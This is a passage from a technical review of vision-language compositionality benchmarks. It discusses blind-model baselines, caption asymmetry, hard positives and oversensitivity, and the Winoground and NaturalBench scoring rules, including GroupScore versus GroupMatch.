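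These two rows also account for most of BlindCap's lead. Without them, it averages 76.0% to CLIP's 73.1%, and CLIP does much better on replaced objects. But BlindCap is at least 13 points ahead on both kinds of swap, which is more worrying because swaps most directly test how the parts of a scene fit together.

The table shows that a model can score 80% on SugarCrepe without access to the pictures. The comparison does not show that blind models beat good VLMs, because the CLIP model in the table is a small one from 2021.

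### Why filtering with one model fails

SugarCrepe had been balanced against blind models, but Udandarao and colleagues found that other blind models still did well on it. The grammar model that had helped filter SugarCrepe averaged 52.7%. Two models from the same family, trained to recognise paraphrases and duplicate questions, averaged 67.8% and 68.5%. Flan-T5-XL, a larger language model, averaged 79.5%. On added objects, the grammar model scored 46.2% and Flan-T5-XL scored 97.2%.

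The paper calls the underlying problem distributional asymmetry, meaning that true and false captions differ systematically because they were produced in different ways. People wrote SugarCrepe's true captions while looking at photographs, and ChatGPT wrote the false ones by editing those captions. A model can use any trace of the editing to spot the false caption, even one that nobody has thought to measure.

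A little probability makes this precise. Let P(a, b) be the chance that a benchmark's method produces a as the true caption and b as the false one. A blind model that sees the two captions in random order does best by guessing whichever assignment is more likely. Its accuracy is then

A = Σ max[P(a, b), P(b, a)],

with the sum taken over all pairs of captions. This equals 50% only if every pair is as likely with the roles reversed. ARO fails badly, since "the horse is eating the grass" can easily be the true caption and "the grass is eating the horse" almost never can. Adversarial refinement balances the roles across groups of pairs that Vera and the grammar model score alike. Within such a group, the true caption can still be the shorter one most of the time.

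Udandarao and colleagues measure the asymmetry by averaging L_unnorm(true) − L_unnorm(false) over a benchmark. A large positive or negative average shows a problem. An average near zero is weaker evidence that there is no problem, because opposite biases in two kinds of item could cancel out.

### How good are the proposed remedies?

The audit recommends taking both captions from the same source, so that both are human-written or both generated. This should remove differences of style, but an edited caption may still differ from an original one. The method in *HNC* (2026) also chooses replacement words so that concepts occur together about as often in false captions as in true ones. This prevents a model from rejecting a caption just because its concepts rarely occur together.

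Another recommendation is to use several true and false captions for each picture. Extra false captions lower the chance score, but they do not remove the asymmetry. ARO's scrambled-caption tests already had four false captions per picture, for a chance score of 20%, and the grammar model still scored 74% on the COCO test.

The most promising recommendation is to match several captions to several pictures at once, as Winoground does. If each caption is true of one picture and false of another, a model can't tell from the caption alone which picture it belongs to. In the formula, every pair then appears equally often in both roles.

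Udandarao and colleagues also advise against relying on a single model as a filter and suggest careful manual selection. Their evidence supports the warning more strongly than the suggestion. People introduce patterns too. In the first VQA dataset, for example, question writers mostly asked about things that were in the picture.

### Newer kinds of altered caption

Benchmarks from 2026 vary widely in how much they do to prevent this problem. *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay et al., 2026) introduces SCoDA, which makes each wrong caption by changing one object, attribute or relation in a true one. A language model wrote the true captions from lists of what each photograph contains, and the researchers kept only replacements that two other language models scored as about as likely as the original. Even so, on some kinds of item, Vera picked the true caption up to 72% of the time,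 and GPT-2, an older language model, up to 75%.

The researchers then discarded items until Vera, GPT-2 and a grammar model all scored close to 50%, which removed more than half of the set. Using three filters is better than using one, and reporting the scores before and after is good practice. The scores come from the same three models used for the balancing, though, so they are weak evidence of how a fourth model would score. After SugarCrepe, it would have been worth testing an unrelated blind model too.

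SCoDA tests each part of a caption alone ("There is a sofa in the image" against "There is a chair in the image") and again within the full caption. CE-CLIP, a training method similar to NegCLIP, gained the most on SugarCrepe, about 6 points over CLIP. On SCoDA it was better than CLIP at recognising single parts (72.6% against 69.5%), but it lost more of that accuracy in full captions (3.7% against 2.3%). Much of its gain on SugarCrepe may therefore come from recognising single parts better, with no improvement in handling them together.

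*Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) avoids some of the asymmetry by starting from the caption instead of the picture. A program combines objects with colours or positions, and an image generator draws the result. In the swap test, the wrong caption for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere gives each object the other's colour. Either caption could equally well have been the true one, so a model should not be able to tell which is correct from the wording alone. This balance may be slightly off if the image generator draws familiar scenes more reliably, because the researchers discarded failed images. A language model that could not see the images scored 51.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

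The paper's second test, called Confusion, also includes captions that repeat an object or a colour, such as "a red cube and a red sphere". With two objects there are 16 captions to choose from. The true caption names two different objects in two different colours, and only 4 of the 16 do that, so a program that ignored the picture and picked at random among those four would score 25%. The paper's conclusion that the benchmark is free of linguistic artifacts therefore does not follow from the blind model's score of 6.5%, which is about the same as guessing among all 16.

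The blind model evidently did not find this rule, and a VLM might not either. But the rule exists, and smaller CLIP models scored between 25% and 35% on these items, so it could matter. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) had already made the general point for text. Although a blind model's success shows that a test can be passed without the image, its failure does not rule that out.

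*Logic Unseen* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) changes only the logic of a caption. "Including the boy on the left" becomes "except the boy on the left", and "Because it is raining heavily, the road is slippery" becomes "Because the road is slippery, it is raining heavily". The paper's benchmark, LogicBench, has over 50,000 image-text pairs in nine logical categories. On multiple-choice questions about ordinary images, people scored 96.3%, and the smaller of two standard CLIP models scored 38.6%.

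LogicBench takes its true captions from human-written datasets and its false ones from five language models, with experts reviewing both. Using five models should make the false captions more varied, but it keeps the split between human and machine writing that made SugarCrepe exploitable. The main results include human scores but no text-only baseline, so it is unclear how well a model could score without seeing the images.

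CLIP's low scores are still informative, for the same reason as on ARO, but its gains from training are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues trained CLIP on negatives written by the same five language models, and its score on ordinary images rose from 38.6% to 81.9%. That looks a lot like NegCLIP's success on rule-made captions. The score also rose on videos and medical images, which the training did not include, but the same models wrote those false captions too.

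Some of the captions labeled false may be true. In one of the paper's examples, a man holds "a spatula and a pan", and the altered caption says "a spatula or a pan". In formal logic, "or" normally includes the case where both are true. The altered caption is an odd way to describe the picture, but rejecting it depends more on knowing how people normally talk than on logic.

### Does a given model use the shortcut?

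A blind model's high score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that any particular VLM uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this distinction on a text task, deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model that saw both.

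They then took items that blind or simple word-counting models had answered correctly and rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed. A model that relied on the second sentence alone would get these wrong. The full model got at least 75% right for every kind of change except one, where it got 42%. So it mostly used the whole input, even though its training data had offered a shortcut. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that results varied, with some models still relying on part of the input.

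For VLMs, it also depends on how researchers score them. Some score a model that writes text by the probability it gives to a caption t after seeing an image i. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, point out that this probability includes how common the caption is in general:

P(t | i) ∝ P(i | t) × P(t).

The second factor, P(t), does not depend on the picture, so the shortcut is part of the score unless researchers remove it. P(t) helps on ARO, because "the grass is eating the horse" is an unlikely sentence, and this kind of scoring gave nearly perfect results there. But it can hurt on SugarCrepe. For a picture of people posing in a kitchen, P(t) is higher for the false caption "people are cooking in a kitchen" because cooking is more usual there. Lin and colleagues correct for this by dividing the score by P(t)^α, where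 α runs from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction).

Recent VLMs score much higher on SugarCrepe than the blind models in the audit. Gandhi and colleagues report 94.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 94.3% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B. (They report 81.0% for CLIP, compared with 72.9% in the audit, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.) These models are probably using the pictures for many items. But they are also much better language models than BlindCap, and we would need to run them without the pictures to know how much that contributes to their scores.

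Changing the picture instead of the caption tests more directly whether training on false captions improved a model's use of images. *CompoSET* (2026) makes a single, controlled edit to each picture and keeps the caption the same, so the wording cannot reveal the answer. NegCLIP scored 7.0% on this benchmark, slightly below a standard CLIP model at 7.8%, and all 22 CLIP-type models scored at or below chance. Edited pictures can also reveal the answer, because generated negatives are often easy to tell from real photographs, as Udandarao and colleagues found. Such tests therefore need a baseline that uses only the images.

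## Reworded captions that keep their meaning

Every altered caption in NegCLIP's training is false, so a model trained this way could learn to treat any change of wording as a change of meaning. If the original caption were "the horse is eating the grass", such a model would rightly reject "the grass is eating the horse", but it would also give a lower score to "the grass is being eaten by the horse", which fits the picture just as well as the original.

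Catching this takes hard positives, here true captions in new wording. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, set two requirements for a model that gives a score s(c, i) for how well caption c matches image i:

- If an edit makes the caption false (cₙ), the score should fall: s(cₙ, i) < s(c, i).
- If an edit keeps the meaning (cₚ), the score should stay about the same: s(cₚ, i) ≈ s(c, i).

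ARO and SugarCrepe test only whether a model rejects captions whose meaning has changed. Kamath and colleagues took pairs of true and false captions from VL-CheckList and ARO and added a hard positive to each, which is a reworded caption that keeps the true caption's meaning. For VL-CheckList, they listed the most common words for colours, sizes, positions and actions, and wrote one fixed replacement for each. "Cutting board next to pan" became "cutting board near pan", while the existing false caption says "far from". For ARO, they swapped the phrases. "The crouched cat and the open door" became "the open door and the crouched cat", while the false caption describes an open cat and a crouched door. This gave 27,443 replacements and 28,748 swaps.

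To measure human performance, two annotators ranked the three captions for 100 items of each kind, with ties allowed. An item counted as correct only if both annotators ranked it correctly. They scored 97% on replacements and 100% on swaps, rounded to 99% overall in the paper's abstract.

### When both true captions must win

In the usual test, a model passes if it scores the original caption above the false one, so guessing succeeds 50% of the time. In the stricter test, it must score both the original and the hard positive, a reworded caption with the same meaning, above the false one. Three captions can be ranked in six orders, and the false one is last in two of them, so guessing succeeds one third of the time. In another two orders, the false caption falls between the two true ones. Kamath and colleagues call a model oversensitive on those items because it treats two captions with the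 same meaning differently.

One of their examples is a picture of brown grass:

| Caption | CLIP | Trained on false captions | Trained on false captions and hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown grass (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Blue grass (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| Chestnut grass (hard positive) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

CLIP scores the blue grass caption higher than the brown grass one, so it fails the usual test. The model in the middle column passes, but it scores the chestnut grass caption lower than the blue grass one. Both models fail the stricter test and count as oversensitive here, though in opposite directions. Only the model in the last column ranks all three captions in an acceptable order.

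### How far the scores fall

According to the abstract, including hard positives lowers CLIP's performance by 12.9% and that of models trained on false captions by up to 38.7%. Both figures are percentage points, and the first is the average of CLIP's drops on replacements (14.9) and swaps (10.9).

The drop for CLIP is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that guessed would also drop 16.7 points, from 50% to 33.3%. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this similarly to Cohen's kappa, by measuring how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score a model covers.

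On replacements, CLIP covers 23% of that distance in the usual test and 20% in the stricter one. On swaps, it covers 21% in the usual test and 24% in the stricter one. CLIP does poorly on both tests, and the hard positives add little evidence of its weakness.

The picture is different for models trained on false captions. SVLC trains CLIP on captions with one word or phrase replaced. DAC does the same and adds longer descriptions of each picture, which come from a language model (DAC-LLM) or from a captioning model that sees one part of the picture at a time (DAC-SAM). These are the results on replacements, in percent:

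| Model | Original beats false | Hard positive beats false | Both beat false | Oversensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 55 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 57 | 52.1 | 21.5 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 52 | 44.5 | 39.9 |
| DAC-SAM | 86.9 | 57 | 55.9 | 32.5 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 50 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| People | 97 | 97 | 97 | 0 |

The "hard positive beats false" column is not in the paper, but it can be calculated from the other three. Call the four columns O, R, A and B. An item where both true captions win adds one to both O and R, and an oversensitive item adds one to only one of them, so O + R = 2A + B.

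DAC-LLM scores 26 points higher than CLIP on the original captions, but it does no better than guessing when a near-synonym replaces one word in the true caption. After correction for guessing, its score falls from 75% in the usual test to 23% in the stricter one. It is only slightly worse than CLIP at recognising hard positives (50% against 55%), but what it learned about the original captions did not extend to them.

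The problem is milder in some trained models, such as NegCLIP and DAC-SAM, which beat CLIP on the stricter test too. Kamath and colleagues report that training on false captions increased oversensitivity "in almost all cases", but their table shows an increase in 10 of 14 comparisons (seven trained models, each tested on two kinds of edit).

### Why false captions alone teach the wrong lesson

If every altered caption in a model's training data is false, two rules would get every training example right. The model could give low scores to captions whose meaning doesn't fit the picture, or to captions that someone has altered, and nothing in the training favours the first rule over the second. (Pun-Tuning, which used two ruined versions of each pun and no rewordings, carried the same risk.) The model scores each caption separately and has no information about whether someone edited it, so in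 practice the second rule would mean giving low scores to wording that looks unlike the original captions.

DAC-LLM's average scores on replacements fit the second rule. It gives 0.160 to original captions, 0.134 to false ones and 0.131 to hard positives, while CLIP gives them 0.234, 0.226 and 0.229. DAC-LLM therefore scores true captions lower than CLIP does, as well as false ones. This matters because people use such scores directly, for example to filter image-caption pairs from the web.

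Kamath and colleagues also argue that oversensitivity to one kind of edit carries over to the other, which would suggest that the models learn to detect edits in general. The evidence for this is weak. Models trained on replacements were oversensitive on 23.2% of swaps, compared with 21.7% for CLIP. Models trained on swaps were oversensitive on 20.7% of replacements, less than CLIP's 23.2%.

### Training on both kinds of edit

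The obvious remedy is to also train on edits that keep a caption's meaning. Kamath and colleagues had a language model write one such edit, called a hard positive, for each of 591,753 COCO captions. They also made one false caption for each and trained CLIP on different combinations of these captions. The first number in each pair is the share of items where the original scored higher than the false caption, and the second is the share where both the original and the hard positive did.

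| Training | Replacements | Oversensitive | Swaps | Oversensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 61.6 / 46.8 | 23.2 | 60.5 / 49.6 | 21.7 |
| False captions | 73.9 / 55.7 | 21.0 | 74.3 / 60.5 | 25.1 |
| Hard positives | 58.5 / 49.8 | 15.8 | 64.1 / 51.2 | 25.0 |
| Both | 69.0 / 58.0 | 16.9 | 73.2 / 61.1 | 22.9 |

Compared with false captions alone, adding hard positives raised the stricter score by 2.3 points on replacements and 0.6 on swaps, but lowered the usual score by 4.9 and 1.1 points, respectively. The improvement is small, and the best model is still about 39 points behind people on both kinds of edit.

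The extra training also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, from 63.3% for CLIP to 49.9%. Most of the drop came from training on COCO, since training on unedited COCO captions alone lowered accuracy to 53.2%. Adding hard positives lowered it by only half a point more than training with false captions did. The paper's main text says that its models did not lose overall performance, which is true of finding the right caption or picture but not of naming objects.

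Training on one kind of edit did not reliably help with the other. A model trained on both true and false replacements was oversensitive on 26.5% of swaps, a higher rate than CLIP's. A model trained only on swaps scored 51.6% on replacements by the stricter measure, well below the 58.0% for the model trained on everything. However, the swap-trained model was oversensitive on only 18.6% of replacements, so some of what it learned may have carried over.

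### SugarCrepe++

Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, applied the same stricter test to 4,757 items from SugarCrepe and reworded the captions much more freely. One picture's original caption is "A tractor and two boats beside the water". The second true caption is "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water", and the false one puts them "far from the water". A language model wrote the second true captions, another copy checked them against the originals, and two people corrected the remaining errors.

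The false caption shares more words with the original than the second true caption does, so a model that relies on wording will tend to pair the original with the false caption. ALBEF and X-VLM beat CLIP on all five types of SugarCrepe item but fell below it on all five types of SugarCrepe++ item. On items with swapped objects, ALBEF scored 63.2% on SugarCrepe and CLIP scored 59.2%. On SugarCrepe++, where guessing would get 33.3%, ALBEF scored 28.9% and CLIP scored 45.2%.

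*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* reports the same split for DAC-LLM, which scores higher than CLIP on SugarCrepe's swaps (74.6% to 62.7%) but lower on SugarCrepe++'s (32.2% to 45.7%). The paper's method joins two pictures side by side and gives the model four true captions and one false one. Two of the true captions contain the same sentences in opposite orders. The best version scored 61.5% on SugarCrepe++'s swaps and also beat CLIP on SugarCrepe.

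Kwon, Min and Sohn (2025), in *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*, got a similar benefit by training CLIP to give paraphrases similar representations. Their model averaged 69.8% on SugarCrepe++, compared with 60.0% for CLIP. CE-CLIP averaged 55.7%, despite its large gain on SugarCrepe.

These results seem to conflict with a claim by Kamath and colleagues that ordinary paraphrases, unlike minimal edits, make oversensitivity worse. Their evidence is a version of SVLC with paraphrases added to its training, but its oversensitivity fell from 39.9% to 29.8% on replacements and rose only from 20.8% to 22.8% on swaps. It did do much worse on the stricter test with swaps (45.4% against 61.6%), so the paraphrases hurt there in some other way. How training uses the true captions may matter more than how closely they follow the original.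 DAC contrasts each true caption with its own altered copy, so an alteration still always signals a false caption, whereas the side-by-side method contrasts all four true captions with the same false one.

A reader can pick out the false caption in SugarCrepe++ without the picture, because the other two captions mean the same thing. People who saw only the captions found the false one 93% to 98% of the time. CLIP scores one caption at a time, so it can't use this shortcut, but a model that reads all three in one prompt can.

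### Models that answer in words

GPT-4o had that advantage in *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts*, a follow-up by the same group (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024). When asked which of three captions did not match the picture, it was right on 65% to 71% of items with swapped objects, depending on caption order. Its accuracy fell to 45% to 54% when the prompt also offered "none" as an answer. Caption order affected a smaller model, BakLLaVA, far more. With one wording of the question, it found the false caption 87% of the time when it came last and 31% when it came second, so it must often have picked the last option regardless of its content.

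Schmalfuss and colleagues tested both requirements on 22 models from 2024 or earlier, using questions instead of captions. Many of the questions compare two pictures, such as "Which animal has longer fur?" A consistent model gives the same answer when the prompt becomes "State which animal has longer fur" and a different one when it becomes "Which animal has shorter fur?" The models had most trouble with edits that change the answer, the opposite of DAC-LLM's problem. Some of those edits are in clumsy English ("Which animal has not longer fur?"), which may explain part of the difficulty.

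More recent work also finds instability under rewording. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions. Three were given images of tissue samples with the questions, and one was given only the text. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8% to 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy, because answers that went from right to wrong roughly balanced those that went from wrong to right.

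Stable answers are not necessarily a good sign either, because a model that ignores the picture can be very stable. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked models yes/no questions about chest X-rays and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the answer. They also replaced the X-ray with a blank image or another patient's X-ray.

| Model | Answer changes under paraphrase | Same answer with a blank image | Answer changes with another patient's X-ray |
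|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

The larger MedGemma is the most consistent of the three, and its answers depend least on the X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan see a trade-off between consistency and use of the image. Three models are too few to establish one, and CheXagent doesn't fit it well, since it changes its answers most under paraphrase but is not the most responsive to the image. A model that gives the same answer when the image is blank may also still have used the X-ray. If most patients don't have the condition in question, the model could correctly answer "no" from the X-ray and still say "no" to a blank.

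Models that score captions need the same pair of measurements. In *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, Lee (2025) measured how far scores move when a caption is reworded and how far they fall when it becomes false. For one version of CLIP, the averages were 0.008 and 0.024. The first number means little without the second, because a model that gave every caption the same score would get a perfect 0. Lee also reports that SigLIP, a well-known model related to CLIP, performed near chance even when the edit replaced one object with another. SigLIP recognises objects well in other tests, so a fault in how the experiment ran the model seems at least as likely as a real weakness.

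### Are the rewordings really equivalent?

Few words have exact synonyms, so a lower score for a hard positive might be justified. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that "next to" can suggest a smaller distance than "near". Their colour replacements, which make up about four in five of the attribute replacements, are even less exact. White becomes "ivory", black becomes "ebony" and blue becomes "sapphire", although a navy shirt is blue without being sapphire. In another example, "cloud above hill" becomes "cloud on top of hill", which arguably describes a different scene.

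The stricter test allows for much of this, because the hard positive only has to score higher than the false caption, not as high as the original. "Sapphire shirt" may be a poor description of a navy shirt, but "yellow shirt" is worse. In some items the two captions are closer in accuracy, such as black socks with "ebony socks" as the hard positive and "dark brown socks" as the false caption. The annotators' 97% suggests that such cases are uncommon, although their sample was only 100 replacements.

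A harder problem is that some of the replacements are strange. Hardly anyone would caption a photograph "ingesting woman", and a model may give that a low score because the wording is rare rather than because the meaning seems different. Swaps avoid this problem because they reuse the same words. On swaps, the scores of CLIP and of the seven models trained on false captions dropped by only 11 to 14 points, a smaller drop than random guessing would produce. The strongest evidence of oversensitivity therefore comes from the replacements, which are the most open to this objection.

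But rare words can't explain the difference between models, since all of them were tested on the same captions. CLIP's success rate was about 6 points lower with the hard positive than with the original, and DAC-LLM's was 37 points lower. Training on false captions must have made DAC-LLM much more sensitive to unusual wording. Common wording can also fail where unusual wording succeeds. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) reports that a robot-control model succeeded at a simulated task every time when told to "fire up the stove", but only 6% of the time when told to "turn on the stove".

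Sadanandan and Behzadan defined paraphrases more strictly, keeping one only if a language model judged that it would have the same yes/no answer as the original question for every possible chest X-ray. Using medical synonyms, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed 6% to 8% of answers. Reframing the question, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", changed 25% to 35%. The reframed questions passed the check, but a radiologist could reasonably see a sign of a condition without concluding that the patient has it.

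## Matched pairs of images and the dispute over scoring

A false caption can give itself away because it is false every time it appears. Researchers can prevent this by adding a second picture that makes the false caption true. Each set then has two pictures and two captions, and every caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other. The same design works with questions, where the right answers look like this:

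| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | yes | no |
| Picture 2 | no | yes |

VQA v2 had already paired one question with two pictures. The second question tests whether the model's answers depend on the question as well as the picture.

A model that ignores the pictures, such as one that always answers yes, gives the same answer to each question for both pictures and is right once per question. It gets two of the four answers right, for an accuracy of 50%. Its group score is zero, because that score gives credit only when all four answers are right.

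A blind model could also vary its answers at random. If it says yes to a question with probability p, it is right about both pictures with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. For two questions the limit is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, or about 6.3%, the same as the probability of getting all four answers right by flipping a coin, (1/2)⁴. A blind model's expected score therefore can't exceed chance, and a model that favors one answer regardless of the picture will score below it.

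### Winoground: the same words in a different order

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had four experts build the 400 sets in *Winoground* by hand. For each set, the experts wrote two captions that use the same words in a different order, and found a photograph in the Getty Images collection to match each caption. In one set, the first caption describes a tree in a shopping cart and the second describes a shopping cart in a tree.

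A model scores all four combinations. Write sᵢⱼ for the score of picture i with caption j, so that s₁₁ and s₂₂ belong to the correct pairs. There are three measures:

- Text score (the right caption for each picture): s₁₁ > s₁₂ and s₂₂ > s₂₁
- Image score (the right picture for each caption): s₁₁ > s₂₁ and s₂₂ > s₁₂
- Group score: all four of these hold

A model that scored image-caption pairs at random would average 25% on the text score and 25% on the image score. An example passes the group score only if the two correct pairs have the two highest of the four scores. There are six ways to choose two pairs from four, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.7%. This is higher than the 1/16 expected from four independent comparisons because the comparisons reuse the same four scores.

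Every model that Thrush and colleagues tested had a group score below 16.7%. The best reached 14.5%, and CLIP got 8%. CLIP picked the right caption for both pictures in 31% of sets, but the right picture for both captions in only 10.5%. When the two photographs came from the same photo series, most models had a group score of zero. The researchers take this as a sign that these models always chose the same picture or the same caption.

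The human group score was 85.5%. Crowd workers saw one picture with one caption and said whether the two matched, and the share who said yes was the score for that combination. Thrush and colleagues suspect that people would do much better if they saw both pictures and both captions together.

Some sets also test things other than word order. *BiVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier analysis that found only 171 of the 400 sets test how words combine. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) reports that 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. A model could fail these for reasons largely unrelated to word order.

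### NaturalBench: questions about ordinary photographs

Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *NaturalBench*, automated most of the work. For the part of their benchmark based on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, they took these steps:

1. They searched for pairs of photographs that both CLIP and BLIP-2 matched wrongly, meaning that at least one wrong caption or picture scored above the right one. This gave about 2,000 pairs.
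2. Annotators removed about 800 pairs in which one caption could describe both photographs.
3. ChatGPT read the two captions and wrote one question with the answer yes for the first picture and no for the second, and another with the answers reversed. It also wrote some multiple-choice questions.
4. Two annotators answered each question while looking at the picture, with "unanswerable" as an option. The researchers kept a question only if both agreed on the answer.

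Including photographs from a second source, the English benchmark has 7,600 picture-question combinations, in 1,900 sets of four. The table gives results in percent. I calculated the last column by raising each model's accuracy to the fourth power, which gives the group score it would get if its errors were independent.

| | Single answers | Both pictures right for a question | Both questions right for a picture | All four right | All four, if errors were independent |
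|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 | 22.5 |
| BLIP-2 (3B) | 56.2 | 14.0 | 17.1 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 got far fewer sets right than they would have if their errors were independent. We would expect this from models that tend to repeat an answer, because repeating an answer guarantees a mistake somewhere in the set. All but one of the 55 models also answered a question correctly for both pictures less often than they answered both questions correctly for a single picture. Li and colleagues attribute this to models giving a question the same answer whatever the picture shows.

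o3 shows little sign of this habit. Its group score is 37 points below that of people, but that is what an error rate of one in seven produces when four answers must all be right. Some bias could still be present, since errors also tend to cluster in difficult sets, which pushes the group score the other way.

Li and colleagues tested the bias more directly, using the probabilities that models gave to the two answers, a₀ and a₁. A model normally chooses a₀ when P(a₀) − P(a₁) is above zero. They instead adjusted this threshold separately for each set so that the model gave each answer exactly twice. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and LLaVA-1.5's rose from 14.4% to 49.7%.

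The new rule requires the two pairs for which a₀ is right to rank above the other two, the same condition as Winoground's group score. This raises the probability of passing by chance from 1/16 to 1/6, but that accounts for only about 10 points of the gain. The models often gave higher scores to the answers that fitted each picture better, but put the threshold in the wrong place. The researchers acknowledge that their adjustment "violates the original task", since a person with one picture and one question has no set from which to work out a threshold.

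The design prevents models from beating chance without seeing the images. GPT-3.5, trained on half of the questions and answers without any images, did no better than chance on the other half, as the p(1 − p) argument guarantees. When trained the same way on six older benchmarks, it scored well above chance. In one of those benchmarks, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is yes 97.5% of the time.

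Li and colleagues say that NaturalBench targets no particular question-answering model, but they chose its Flickr30K pairs from those that confused CLIP and BLIP-2. Many of the models they tested use CLIP to process images, so the scores may make those models look worse than they would on similar photographs chosen another way.

### One set of scores, two verdicts

In October 2025, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argued that Winoground's group score, which they call GroupScore, systematically underestimates models. They proposed a replacement called GroupMatch, which considers the two possible ways to pair the pictures with the captions and asks which has the higher total:

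s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁.

Here is a set on which the two rules disagree:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | **0.30** | 0.28 |
| Picture 2 | 0.33 | **0.34** |

The correct pairs are in bold. Each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other (0.30 against 0.28, and 0.34 against 0.33), so the model passes the text score. Caption 2 also scores higher with its own picture, but Caption 1 scores higher with Picture 2 (0.33) than with Picture 1 (0.30), so the model fails GroupScore. It passes GroupMatch because the correct pairs total 0.64 and the wrong ones total 0.61.

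The model fails GroupScore because Picture 2 gets higher scores than Picture 1 with both captions. Suppose each score is made up of three parts:

sᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bⱼ + mᵢⱼ,

where aᵢ is how well picture i scores with any caption, bⱼ is how well caption j scores with any picture, and mᵢⱼ is how well the two fit each other. Both totals in GroupMatch contain a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so those parts cancel and only the fit remains. In GroupScore, a picture that scores well with everything can outweigh a small difference in fit, and so can a caption that does.

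A blind model still scores zero under GroupMatch. Its scores depend only on the captions, so the two totals are equal, and a tie counts as a failure.

If a model scores at random, each of the two pairings is equally likely to have the higher total, so the chance level is 1/2. For larger sets of k pictures and k captions, Zhu and colleagues prove that chance is (k − 1)!/(2k − 1)! under GroupScore and 1/k! under GroupMatch. With three pictures and three captions, chance is 1/60 under GroupScore and 1/6 under GroupMatch.

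The table shows their results on Winoground. The last two columns show what share of the gap between guessing and a perfect score each model covers.

| Model | GroupScore | GroupMatch | GroupScore, corrected for guessing | GroupMatch, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% | 64% | 83% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 67.00% | −8% | 34% |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | 60.00% | −11% | 20% |
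| Guessing | 16.67% | 50.00% | 0% | 0% |

SigLIP's rise from 10.25% to 67% is less dramatic than it looks, because random guessing would score 50%. But 67% on 400 sets is well above that, so SigLIP has some ability to tell the pairs apart, which its GroupScore did not show.

### How much does the stricter score hide?

GroupMatch is an easier test, so every model should score higher on it, even one with no preference for any picture, caption or answer. We can estimate how much higher with the signal detection model, in which d′ measures how well a model tells right pairs from wrong ones. The table gives the expected scores of three hypothetical models without such preferences.

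| | Single yes/no answers | All four answers right | GroupScore | GroupMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (d′ = 0) | 50% | 6% | 17% | 50% |
| Moderate (d′ = 1) | 69% | 23% | 46% | 84% |
| Strong (d′ = 2) | 84% | 50% | 77% | 98% |

The same moderate model gets 23%, 46% or 84% of sets right, depending on the scoring rule. GroupMatch gives the highest figure because it combines four pieces of evidence into one choice between two options.

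SigLIP's GroupMatch of 67% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.44. A model with that d′ and no preferences for particular pictures or captions should have a GroupScore of about 28%, but SigLIP's was 10.25%. This supports Zhu and colleagues, since such preferences must have made SigLIP fail many sets. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives a GroupScore of 59%, below the 69.75% it got, so the easier rule could explain its whole improvement.

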